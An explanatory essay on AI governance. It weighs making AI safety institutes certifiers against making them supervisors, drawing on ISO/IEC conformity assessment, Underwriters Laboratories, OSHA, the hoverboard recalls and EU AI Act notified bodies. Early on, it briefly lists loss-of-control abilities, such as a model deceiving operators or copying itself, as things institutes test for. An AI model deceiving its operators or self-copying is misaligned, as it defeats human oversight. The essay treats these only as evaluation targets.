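# AI safety institutes as certifiers instead of supervisors

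## Standards, certificates, accreditation and enforcement: who does what

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests and studies advanced artificial intelligence. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The institutes mostly test frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science,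 Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding paper, listed four subjects for testing: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or self-copying. The American centre concentrates on national security. In May 2026 CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and said that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

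The institutes test models only with developers' consent. AISI sees models before release under voluntary agreements (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express) and has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the resulting gap in access at 17 days. The American agreements are also voluntary and have no basis in statute, as The Next Web noted when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI security expressly excludes compulsory licensing and preclearance (*Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, MeriTalk). The institutes therefore neither license models nor punish developers, and a company can ignore their findings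 without breaking the law.

One proposal would make AI safety institutes certifiers. An institute would test an AI system against a published standard and, if the system passed, say so in writing, while a regulator kept the power to give orders and impose penalties. Makers of physical goods have worked under a similar division of labour for more than a century. The general name for this testing and certification is conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as a demonstration "that specified requirements are fulfilled". An organisation that does this work, such as a testing laboratory or a certifier, is called a conformity-assessment body.

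### The path of an electric kettle

Before anyone can assess whether a kettle sold in Britain is safe, somebody has to write down what a safe kettle does. For electrical goods, IEC committees do this. IEC 60335, a series of standards on household appliances, covers kettles. It sets requirements a technician can check, such as how hot the handle gets, how much current leaks to the outer surface, and what happens when somebody switches the kettle on empty. Manufacturers don't have to follow such a standard, but doing so often brings a legal advantage. In the EU, once the Official Journal has cited a harmonised European standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. British law has a similar mechanism.

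The manufacturer sends a few sample kettles to a testing laboratory. Technicians boil them, strike them with a calibrated hammer, run them dry and record the results. Their report gives figures for those samples only and does not guarantee that kettles made later will perform the same way.

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. To certify a kettle, the certifier's staff review the laboratory's report and visit the factory to check that the kettles on the line match the samples. If the evidence is good enough, they issue a certificate and license the maker to print the certifier's mark on the box. Private bodies inspect companies and award certificates, though people often credit this work to ISO. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that ISO does neither.

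Anyone can issue a certificate, so in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks certifiers and laboratories. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) lists the ANSI National Accreditation Board and the Standards Council of Canada as its North American counterparts. UKAS assessors read a laboratory's records, watch its staff at work and, if satisfied, grant accreditation, which is a formal finding that a conformity-assessment body is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work. A laboratory accredited to test household appliances is therefore not accredited to test pacemakers unless its scope includes them.

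Nobody described so far has any power over the shop that sells the kettle. If certified kettles start to melt, the certifier can only suspend or withdraw its certificate and stop the maker from using the mark. A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products in use, can order the kettles to be corrected or withdrawn from sale. In Britain the Office for Product Safety and Standards and local trading standards officers do this. They don't need a certifier's agreement, and they can act against a kettle even if its paperwork is perfect.

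Finally, courts hear prosecutions, manufacturers' challenges to a regulator's orders, and damages claims from people with burns. A certificate may help the manufacturer show that it took care, but ISO/IEC add to their definition the warning that the assurance it conveys is not by itself a legal guarantee.

A certificate is optional for a kettle. The law lets the maker assess its own product and sign a declaration, though large retailers may also want a certifier's mark. For some riskier products, EU law requires the maker to use a notified body, a conformity-assessment body that a member state has designated for the purpose.

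### Testing, inspection and two kinds of certification

Examining the kettle, the factory and the certifier are different jobs, and each has its own international standard for the bodies that do it.

| Activity | What the assessor establishes | Example from the kettle | Standard for the assessing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | One or more characteristics of an item, by a set procedure | Leakage current in milliamperes | ISO/IEC 17025 |
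| Inspection | Whether an item meets detailed requirements or, on professional judgement, general ones | An inspector examines a shipment before it leaves port | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Management-system certification | Whether an organisation runs its affairs as a standard requires | The factory's quality-control system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Product certification | Whether a product meets its standard, and goes on meeting it | The kettle model | ISO/IEC 17065 |
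| Accreditation | Whether a laboratory, inspection body or certifier is competent and impartial | UKAS assesses the laboratory and the certifier | ISO/IEC 17011 |

A test produces a result, and someone else may decide whether it is good enough. Inspection relies more on the inspector's judgement. Product certification can use tests, inspections and audits. ISO/IEC define an audit as gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far requirements are met. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the person who makes the final certification decision must not have carried out the evaluation.

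The difference between certifying a product and certifying a management system causes the most trouble in AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic hold certificates under it, and in January 2026 UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its scheme for the standard. As CEPA explains, such a certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing AI risks. It does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Certifying the model itself would be product certification, which is closer to what people mean when they propose that an institute certify AI systems.

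The type of assessment depends on who carries it out. First-party assessment is done by the organisation that makes or supplies the thing being assessed, and a first-party statement of conformity is called a declaration. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser. Third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest, and only a third party can certify. If a company hires an external evaluator and controls its work, ISO/IEC still class the work as first-party, so an AI developer that directs the testing firm it hires has not obtained a third-party assessment.

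A government institute may not qualify as a third party under the ISO/IEC definitions. ISO/IEC give regulators that implement consumer-protection law, and government procurement bodies, as examples of second parties, because they represent users. A state that buys frontier models, or tests them for its own national security, arguably has a user's interest too. Its institute would need some distance from that interest before its statements counted as certification in the strict sense. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An institute could be wholly independent of a developer and still not be fully impartial, for instance if its minister was seeking investment from the same company.

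### Scope, version and period

Every certificate has a scope, the range of things or characteristics it covers. The kettle's certificate typically lists the model numbers, the edition of the standard and the factory. If the maker switches to a cheaper thermostat, the certifier has to review the change before the certificate can cover the new kettle. If the committee tightens the standard, the existing certificate still refers to the old edition.

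Certificates can also become outdated, so certifiers systematically repeat their assessments to keep them valid, which ISO/IEC call "surveillance". This can include return visits to the factory and new samples from the production line. Certifiers of management systems work in three-year cycles, with an audit at least once a year. If a check goes badly, the certifier can suspend the certificate for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it.

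These arrangements are harder to apply to software, because a developer can change it far more often than a factory retools. A finding about a model with its safeguards on does not carry over to the same model with them off, or to the version that follows a month later. A bill introduced by US Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler in November 2026 would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review covered models before their first release and again before deployment after "substantial modifications". The meaning of that phrase would determine which changes require another review.

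### Four roles for an institute

As a certifier, an institute would assess models or developers against a published standard and formally attest to the result. AISI already does much of the testing, although its founding paper said it did not aim to designate any system "safe". It would have to add the standard, the decision to pass or fail, and surveillance after certification.

An AI safety institute could instead act as an accreditor or licensor, deciding which private firms are fit to assess AI. An accreditor confirms that a firm is competent. A licensor's approval is required by statute, either for the firm to do the work or for the work to have legal effect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something near the accreditor's role. They would have AISI help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI in areas such as critical national infrastructure, and let UKAS certify the firms that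 meet them (in ISO/IEC's terms, accredit them). California's framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) also relies on government approval. Under it, government designates or licenses private assessors of AI systems, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes. An institute could not comfortably combine this role with the certifier's, because ISO/IEC 17011 bars an accreditor from selling the services it accredits.

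A reference laboratory develops and checks the methods that other laboratories use and helps resolve disagreements between their results, but it does not certify anything. AISI has taken some steps toward this role with Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. It is also moving into standards and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Writing standards is a separate task that an institute could combine with other roles, and ISO/IEC allow a certifier to own the scheme it operates.

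The last possibility is to become a supervisor, a public authority that watches firms continuously and can give them binding orders. Britain has several proposals for one. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). A House of Commons committee then proposed a longer list of powers, including pausing high-risk training, prohibiting deployment and requiring independent verification of developers' safety claims. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to hold those powers, while AISI would supply technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Ministers have promised amendments to the Cyber Security and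 Resilience Bill that deal with serious AI incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads one new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

### The argument for the certifier role

The case for making an institute a certifier and leaving enforcement to someone else rests on the four premises below. We can test them against similar arrangements in other fields: electrical testing in the United States, breast implants in Europe, cryptographic modules, and pollution audits in Gujarat.

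1. Experts can write safety requirements as testable standards. The kettle committee could agree on a temperature for the handle. For a frontier model, a requirement such as "gives no serious help to someone building a weapon" would have to become a set of tests with a pass mark, and two competent laboratories would have to reach the same verdict. When the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices how certification had developed there, it found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because principles, standards and assessment methods had to come first. That is the account in CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). The premise has a political half as well. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group complained that early AI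 standards described how to make decisions without settling what the decisions were for, and argued that governments have to supply the objectives. Somebody with a mandate must choose how much risk is acceptable before an engineer can turn the choice into a threshold.

2. A public institute can test against those standards competently. This takes staff, money and access to models, and the institutes are unevenly supplied. The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Certifying is also a different trade from research. A research team can publish an interesting result and leave the question open, whereas a certifier has to answer yes or no, on a timetable, for every applicant, and give like cases the same answer.

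3. Keeping certification apart from enforcement protects candour and independence. The thought is that a developer will show more to a body that cannot fine it. The models that reach CAISSI with their safeguards removed are the sort of cooperation that advocates of separation want to preserve. A certifier that does not have to order a product off the market may also find it easier to report a failure plainly. A Tony Blair Institute paper, which Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* summarises, urged the British government to resist calls to turn its institute into a regulator and to make it an independent scientific body at arm's length. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta helped to develop that paper. Their firms had an interest in the answer, which does not make the answer wrong. The danger on the other side is capture,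 the drift of an assessor or regulator towards serving those it is meant to check, and a certifier that relies on developers' goodwill for access is exposed to it. Governments can lean on an institute too: CNA relayed a report in October 2026 that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

4. A regulator can and will act on the results. A failed test protects nobody if the developer may release the model anyway, so some authority needs the legal power to respond and the will to use it. The Commons committee counted the lack of powers to halt unsafe development and deployment among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. The United States has shown that it can find such a power, but the test results seem to have had little to do with its use. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, its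 own testing centre had apparently examined the technology days earlier, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision.

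## Underwriters Laboratories and the American testing-laboratory system

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organisation founded in Chicago, has tested electrical goods since 1894. Much of the electrical equipment that American employers buy must now carry a mark from UL or one of its competitors. UL has never had the power to fine a manufacturer or order a product withdrawn from sale, so its history shows what a certifier can achieve without such powers and where it has needed help from a body that has them.

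### Insurers' money

The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 in Chicago put miles of new electrical wiring inside buildings made of jute and plaster. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, the insurers sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. His employers there had already turned down his idea for a testing service. Merrill checked the fair's wiring and exhibits, and the insurers wrote the policies, at least partly because of his inspections.

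Fire insurers and some equipment makers then backed Merrill in opening a laboratory above a Chicago fire station. Brady's *129 Years* puts the cost of its equipment at $350. Merrill's first report, signed on 24 March 1894, dealt with an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill agreed it was fireproof but would not call it non-absorbent or an insulator. The next year his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

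Insurers had good reason to want accurate test results. They would have to pay for fires if the laboratory passed a dangerous lamp, and would turn away good customers or overcharge them if it failed a safe one. But a manufacturer mostly wants its product to pass. UL's Illinois charter allowed it to contract with manufacturers about recommending their appliances to insurance organisations, and UL sent favourable results to insurers who subscribed to its bulletins. Merrill recalled sitting up at night with a colleague to make their first sprinkler reports "as nearly bombproof as we could make them".

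However, insurers cared more about fire than about other hazards. The work of UL and its allies helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did resist fire and, according to the authorised history, saved many lives, but it also killed people who inhaled it while mining, manufacturing or removing it. The fire tests were correct, but they did not measure the danger of inhaling asbestos.

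In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association that had supported it, and relied on fees from manufacturers instead. Merrill wanted to be free of what some outsiders saw as the board's agenda, and the board was tired of the risk of being drawn into lawsuits over UL's findings. Manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, and in this period about half failed. UL therefore had no direct financial reason to pass a product, but a manufacturer could still prefer a lenient tester for its next one, a problem that researchers later measured among pollution auditors in Gujarat. Insurers kept some control over quality because UL set up councils of outside experts, many of them prominent underwriters, with authority to review and approve its findings.

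### From sample to mark

The basic steps of a UL listing have changed little. A manufacturer applies and describes its device, and UL specifies the number and sizes of samples it needs. Engineers test the samples against a published standard, often by abusing them. Early staff heated safes and dropped them, and exposed roofing to flames and artificial hurricanes. In 1916 an investigation took a month on average, though some took six months.

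A manufacturer whose product failed could read the standard, change the design and pay for another test. UL took pride in not acting as the manufacturer's consulting engineer. This separation is useful because an engineer who has told a manufacturer how to fix a heater is poorly placed to judge whether the fix worked.

If the product passes, UL adds it to a published list or lets the manufacturer attach UL's label, a service it began in 1906. The factory receives a handbook describing what UL approved. An inspector goes through the first batch step by step and comes back regularly, normally without warning, to check that production still matches the handbook. UL once inspected and tested every section of fire hose. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart S—Electrical*, equipment now counts as "listed" or "labeled" only if the laboratory periodically inspects its production.

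By 1923 UL was issuing fifty million labels a month, but its effect on the number of fires is harder to measure. The authorised history credits UL with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths but doesn't estimate how many would have occurred without it. American fire losses were still nearly $500 million in 1921, and building codes and construction methods were changing at the same time. The evidence that testing changed designs is stronger. After the first sprinkler reports, manufacturers whom UL had criticised came to see Merrill and began making improvements.

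### How OSHA uses private laboratories

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, once named particular testing laboratories in its rules. OSHA's *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988) replaced the names with criteria under which any laboratory could apply for recognition. OSHA calls a private organisation that meets the criteria a nationally recognised testing laboratory, and recognised the first in 1989.

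The criteria, now in eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (29 CFR 1910.7), require a laboratory to be able to test the products it certifies, to control the use of its mark, to inspect factories, and to have fair procedures for reaching findings and handling complaints. The laboratory must also be "completely independent" of the employers who have to use approved equipment and of anyone who makes or sells the equipment it tests.

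A laboratory applying for recognition lists the products and test methods it wants OSHA to cover. OSHA's assessors usually visit, and the agency publishes a preliminary finding and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. Recognition lasts five years, and the laboratory pays for OSHA's reviews and audits. OSHA can revoke all or part of a laboratory's recognition, but it must first give the laboratory a chance to correct the problem and, if the laboratory asks for a hearing, prove its case there. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported that OSHA had removed Applied Research Laboratories from the programme.

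Recognition matters mainly because a separate rule, 29 CFR 1910.303, creates demand for the laboratories' marks. Under that rule, electrical equipment in workplaces is acceptable "only if approved". OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* explains that approval generally means certification by a recognised laboratory. The exceptions are kinds of equipment that no laboratory certifies, which another public authority can inspect, and custom-made equipment, for which the employer keeps the manufacturer's test data. In all, OSHA requires certification for 39 types of product.

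The duty to use certified equipment falls on the employer. An OSHA inspector can check a workshop's equipment for the certification mark and penalise the employer if it is missing. OSHA has no authority over the manufacturer, which can legally skip certification but may then have few employers willing to buy from it.

| Body | What it decides | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Whether samples and later production meet the test standard | Refuse or withdraw its mark |
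| OSHA | Which laboratories to recognise, for which standards; whether employers use approved equipment | Revoke recognition; penalise employers |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Whether a consumer product presents a serious hazard | Seek a recall; have imports stopped |
| Local inspectors | Which certifications the local code accepts; whether an installation complies | Refuse to approve the installation |

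OSHA does not write the test standards, and it says that recognising a laboratory does not endorse the equipment the laboratory certifies. The laboratory never sees most of the buildings where people install its listed products, so the employer and the local inspector are responsible for catching mistakes such as a well-made cable installed in a damp wall it was not designed for.

The weakest part of the arrangement may be independence. OSHA treats all laboratories recognised for the same standard as capable and does not rank them. Manufacturers get quotes directly from the laboratories and can pick the cheapest or fastest, so OSHA relies on audits to catch any laboratory that competes by being careless. The requirement that laboratories be "completely" independent is also less strict than it looks. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, OSHA made a preliminary finding that a laboratory's ownership and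 organisation failed this requirement, but under OSHA's policy a laboratory exposed to commercial or financial pressure may still keep its recognition.

### The hoverboard fires

Self-balancing scooters, or hoverboards, were among the best-selling holiday gifts in the United States in 2015. Their lithium-ion batteries could short-circuit and catch fire, and no safety standard specifically covered their electrical systems. According to UL (2016), consumers reported 52 hoverboard fires to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, with more than $2 million in property damage.

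UL responded with UL 2272, an "outline of investigation" for the boards' electrical systems, which was in use within weeks of the first reports. An outline of investigation is a set of requirements that UL can issue quickly, before a committee of interested parties has agreed on a full standard. UL 2272 covered only the electrical system, so a board could meet it and still cause falls.

UL could refuse its mark to a bad board, but it could not stop an importer from selling one without the mark, as the CPSC could. On 18 February 2016, Howell, the agency's acting head of compliance, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers urging them to make sure their boards met the applicable voluntary standards, including UL 2272 (Howell, 2016). Howell added that the agency considered boards that did not meet the standards defective and that they might present a "substantial product hazard". As Product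 Law Perspective, a legal commentary site, pointed out, the phrase comes from the statute that allows the CPSC to act against dangerous products. UL 2272 remained formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it now risked a recall or the seizure of its goods at the border.

No board on sale at the time met the standard, according to ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016). The agency later told consumers that any board bought before 29 January 2016 was non-compliant. Recalls followed in the summer, and a list dated 7 July, reproduced by ILPI (2016), includes PTX Performance Products, Yuka Clothing and Hoverboard LLC as companies recalling boards because of the fire hazard.

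Dangerous boards remained on the market despite the threat. On 22 February 2018 the CPSC replaced Howell's letter with a firmer one. Kaye (2018) described a fire that local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard that did not comply with UL 2272, and told companies that following the standard "significantly reduces the risk" of injury and death. The agency's judgement is probably right, but recalls, border seizures and public alarm were also reducing the number of dangerous boards in use, so the standard's effect is difficult to isolate. The CPSC also warned buyers that even a compliant board might overheat or catch fire.

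The system responded only after the fires, but it then worked quickly. UL supplied the technical requirements in weeks, and a regulator writing its own rule would have struggled to move as fast. The CPSC could make those requirements obligatory in practice because its existing statute was broad enough. An AI certifier would need a regulator with similarly broad power, or its first standard for a new hazard would bind only the companies that volunteered to follow it.

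### Who owns the tester, and who interprets the standard

Underwriters Laboratories is now three organisations, as UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes. UL Research Institutes does research, UL Standards & Engagement is a non-profit that develops standards, and UL Solutions is a company that tests and certifies products for paying customers.

In 2024 UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit standards body, began selling shares in the testing company, UL Solutions, to the public, and it received the proceeds of the first offering. UL Solutions' draft prospectus reserved up to 5 per cent of the shares for directors, trustees, officers and employees of all three organisations. By September the company was trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and UL Solutions (2024) announced that the non-profit was selling another 20 million shares, worth about $1 billion at the market price of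 $49.90. The organisations have also shared leaders. Brady was president of UL Research Institutes while he chaired the board of UL Standards & Engagement.

The arrangement gives the standards body a large source of money that does not depend on any one manufacturer. But the people who write the standards work for a shareholder in a company that earns fees by testing against them. That incentive could make the standards too lenient towards customers, or could just as easily make them demand more testing than safety requires. These risks are reasons to watch the relationship, but they do not show that UL has weakened a standard or passed a bad product. There is some protection because, under OSHA's rules, test standards should generally come from a process open to industry, users, consumers and government.

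An open process can still go wrong, as a dispute over boiler parts showed. Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer, was beginning to win customers from McDonnell & Miller, the dominant supplier of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's version had a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code. In 1971 he and colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. The chairman then helped prepare ASME's unfavourable reply, which McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

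Hydrolevel sued for restraint of trade. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME itself was liable. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the majority thought liability would encourage the society to police them. After a retrial on damages, the case settled for $4.75 million.

The chairman worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, so an insurer's involvement did not keep the process honest. Excluding industry would be a poor remedy, because it has much of the expertise. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an ethics article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends participation by people with commercial interests if they disclose those interests, act in good faith and are part of a balanced group. An AI institute that relied on developers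 to interpret its standards would need similar rules. If it were a US federal agency, it would probably lack ASME's incentive to enforce them, because American antitrust law does not apply to the federal government.

### UL's certificates for AI products

On 31 October 2025 UL published UL 3115, an outline of investigation for AI-based products, and UL Solutions announced a certification service based on it. The company said it would test and assess products for qualities such as robustness, reliability, privacy, fairness and security. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services* says the framework covers products before and during deployment, and lists risks including malfunction, misuse and malicious attacks.

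The service is narrower in practice. In an interview with Robert Slone on its website, UL Solutions says it currently delivers its AI services "entirely through document review". Customers submit documents showing how they built and govern their systems, and UL's staff assess these. The company also emphasises monitoring and recertification because AI systems change.

A review of documents, like the management-system certificates that AI developers already hold, cannot show how the product behaves when someone tries to misuse it. UL's engineers never certified a fire door based on the manufacturer's description, and a buyer who knows the UL mark from electrical goods could easily assume that UL had run the AI system too. UL Solutions sells its AI services partly as a way for companies to distinguish their brands and support their marketing claims, which makes that misunderstanding more likely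 to matter.

### Why the electrical system worked

UL's engineers could measure what they were worried about. Their curve of furnace temperature against time became a national standard in 1920 and gave builders a common way to rate how long almost any construction would withstand a fire. UL found that ordinary wood lath and plaster lasted about five minutes once the contents of a room were fully alight. AI testers have no comparable measure for most dangerous capabilities, and a low score may mean only that they asked the wrong questions.

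Unlike many AI models, the products also stayed the same long enough for the test results to be useful. A factory would make the same electric iron for years, so a month of testing was reasonable, and an inspector could later compare a newly made iron with the approved design.

The insurers who first backed UL had to pay for losses when its judgments were wrong. Some American proposals would give insurers, rather than auditors, a similar role in AI, but this depends on developers being liable for losses that insurers can price. The people whose homes caught fire in 2015 also suffered losses, but neither they nor their insurers had any say over what an importer sold.

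Manufacturers also need a reason to seek the mark, and at first it need not come from a regulator. UL was issuing fifty million labels a month nearly half a century before Congress created OSHA, because fire insurers used its test results and safety codes drew on them. Hoverboard importers faced no such pressure, so they had little reason to pay for a certificate until the CPSC threatened to recall their boards.

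## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

OSHA's rules require American employers to buy certified equipment but place no duty on manufacturers. EU product law binds manufacturers, who may not sell some riskier goods until a notified body has issued a certificate. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends this system to AI. Much like the proposal for AI safety institutes, it separates assessors from enforcers, but it requires outside assessment for only a small part of the AI market.

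Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most high-risk systems are classified as such because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces or ranking job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already need third-party assessment under a law listed in Annex I.

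### Becoming a notified body

Each member state appoints a notifying authority, which decides which organisations may assess AI systems as notified bodies and then monitors those organisations. Under Article 28, the authority may not offer the assessments that notified bodies perform, and the official who approves an applicant must not be the one who examined it.

*Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that article of the Act, lists what an applicant sends. The applicant describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to understand, and attaches an accreditation certificate "where one exists". An applicant without a certificate must prove its competence with other documents. The notifying authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under Article 30, they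 have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not.

Accreditation is therefore optional but useful. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) call it the preferred way for a notified body to show technical competence, though they work for Germany's accreditation body and might be expected to favour accreditation. They report that the European association of accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the AI Act's third-party procedure covers a system's technical documentation as well as the company's management.

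Designation has a scope, like accreditation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added a list of codes to specify that scope. A body that wanted to assess face recognition would presumably apply under AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. Agentic AI has no code of its own and shares AIH 0401 with every other "emerging" technology that the list does not mention, so a designation under that code would be weak evidence that the assessor understood agents.

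*Article 31*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, gives the conditions that a notified body must meet. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its senior managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and they may not sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body needs liability insurance and permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant AI, data and legal requirements. It may subcontract work only if the provider agrees, and it remains responsible for the work under Article 33.

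Private notified bodies still work under contract to the providers they assess. Jacobs and colleagues note that this is a common criticism of the Act, and the PIP breast-implant case will test it. The main safeguard is that the notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. Under Article 37 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission also investigates doubts about a notified body's competence and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act.

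Under Article 36, when a notified body loses its designation, a certificate it properly issued can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the system. This protects providers from an assessor's failure, provided that a second assessor has the staff to take on the work.

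### A face-recognition system under Article 43

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces on a football stadium's cameras with photographs of banned supporters, and that data-protection law allows the stadium to use it. This is remote biometric identification, a high-risk use under point 1 of Annex III. Software that unlocks a phone is not in this category, because it only confirms that users are who they claim to be.

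According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may either assess the system itself or go to a notified body. It can also rely on common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the provider has followed only part of the standard, it must use a notified body.

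Self-assessment follows Annex VI. The company checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and verifies that it developed the software as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking to declare that the system complies with EU product law. No outsider has to see the evidence before the stadium switches the system on, although a market surveillance authority can ask for it later.

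Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses a company's software in two steps. Assessors first examine the quality management system, meaning the company's arrangements for designing and testing software, managing data, and monitoring the product after sale. They then examine the technical documentation, which describes the software's purpose, design, training data and test results. They can access the training and test data where they need it, and can ask the company for more tests. If the company's own tests don't satisfy them, they must run tests themselves.

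Under the Annex VII procedure, assessors can get access to the trained model and its parameters only through a reasoned request, after they have exhausted other reasonable ways of checking the system. An AI safety institute works in almost the opposite order, since its staff usually begin by prompting the model. The Annex VII procedure may suit a face-matching system, whose error rates a company can measure and document, but it would suit a frontier model less well, because the developer may not know about the abilities that matter most and so cannot document them.

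If the AI system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years, or up to five for AI in products covered by Annex I. The notified body can renew the certificate after a new assessment. In the meantime, it periodically audits the company's quality management system and may retest the AI system. Article 44 requires it to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the AI system stops complying and the company does not correct the problem in time. The company can appeal. Only the market surveillance authority can order the AI system off the market.

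### When a change requires a new assessment

A "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment even if the stadium keeps using the system. Article 3 defines it as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A new colour scheme for the operator's screen would not require a new assessment, but adapting the software to judge whether spectators looked angry would, because it would change the system's purpose.

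When software continues to learn after sale, changes to its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This sensibly avoids a new assessment for every routine update, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. Assessors will have to decide how much change to approve before seeing it.

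The choice of procedure also affects who decides whether a change is substantial. A company that used a notified body must report changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A company that assessed itself initially decides alone whether a change is substantial.

### Few systems need an outside assessor

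Biometrics is the only use in Annex III for which the Act can require a notified body. A provider whose software ranks job applicants, marks examinations or helps run a power grid must follow the self-assessment procedure. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

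Jacobs and colleagues criticise this arrangement. They argue that a single inspection reveals little about software that changes or behaves in ways nobody can fully predict, so somebody has to keep checking how the provider manages it. Annex VI has no equivalent to the notified body's repeated audits.

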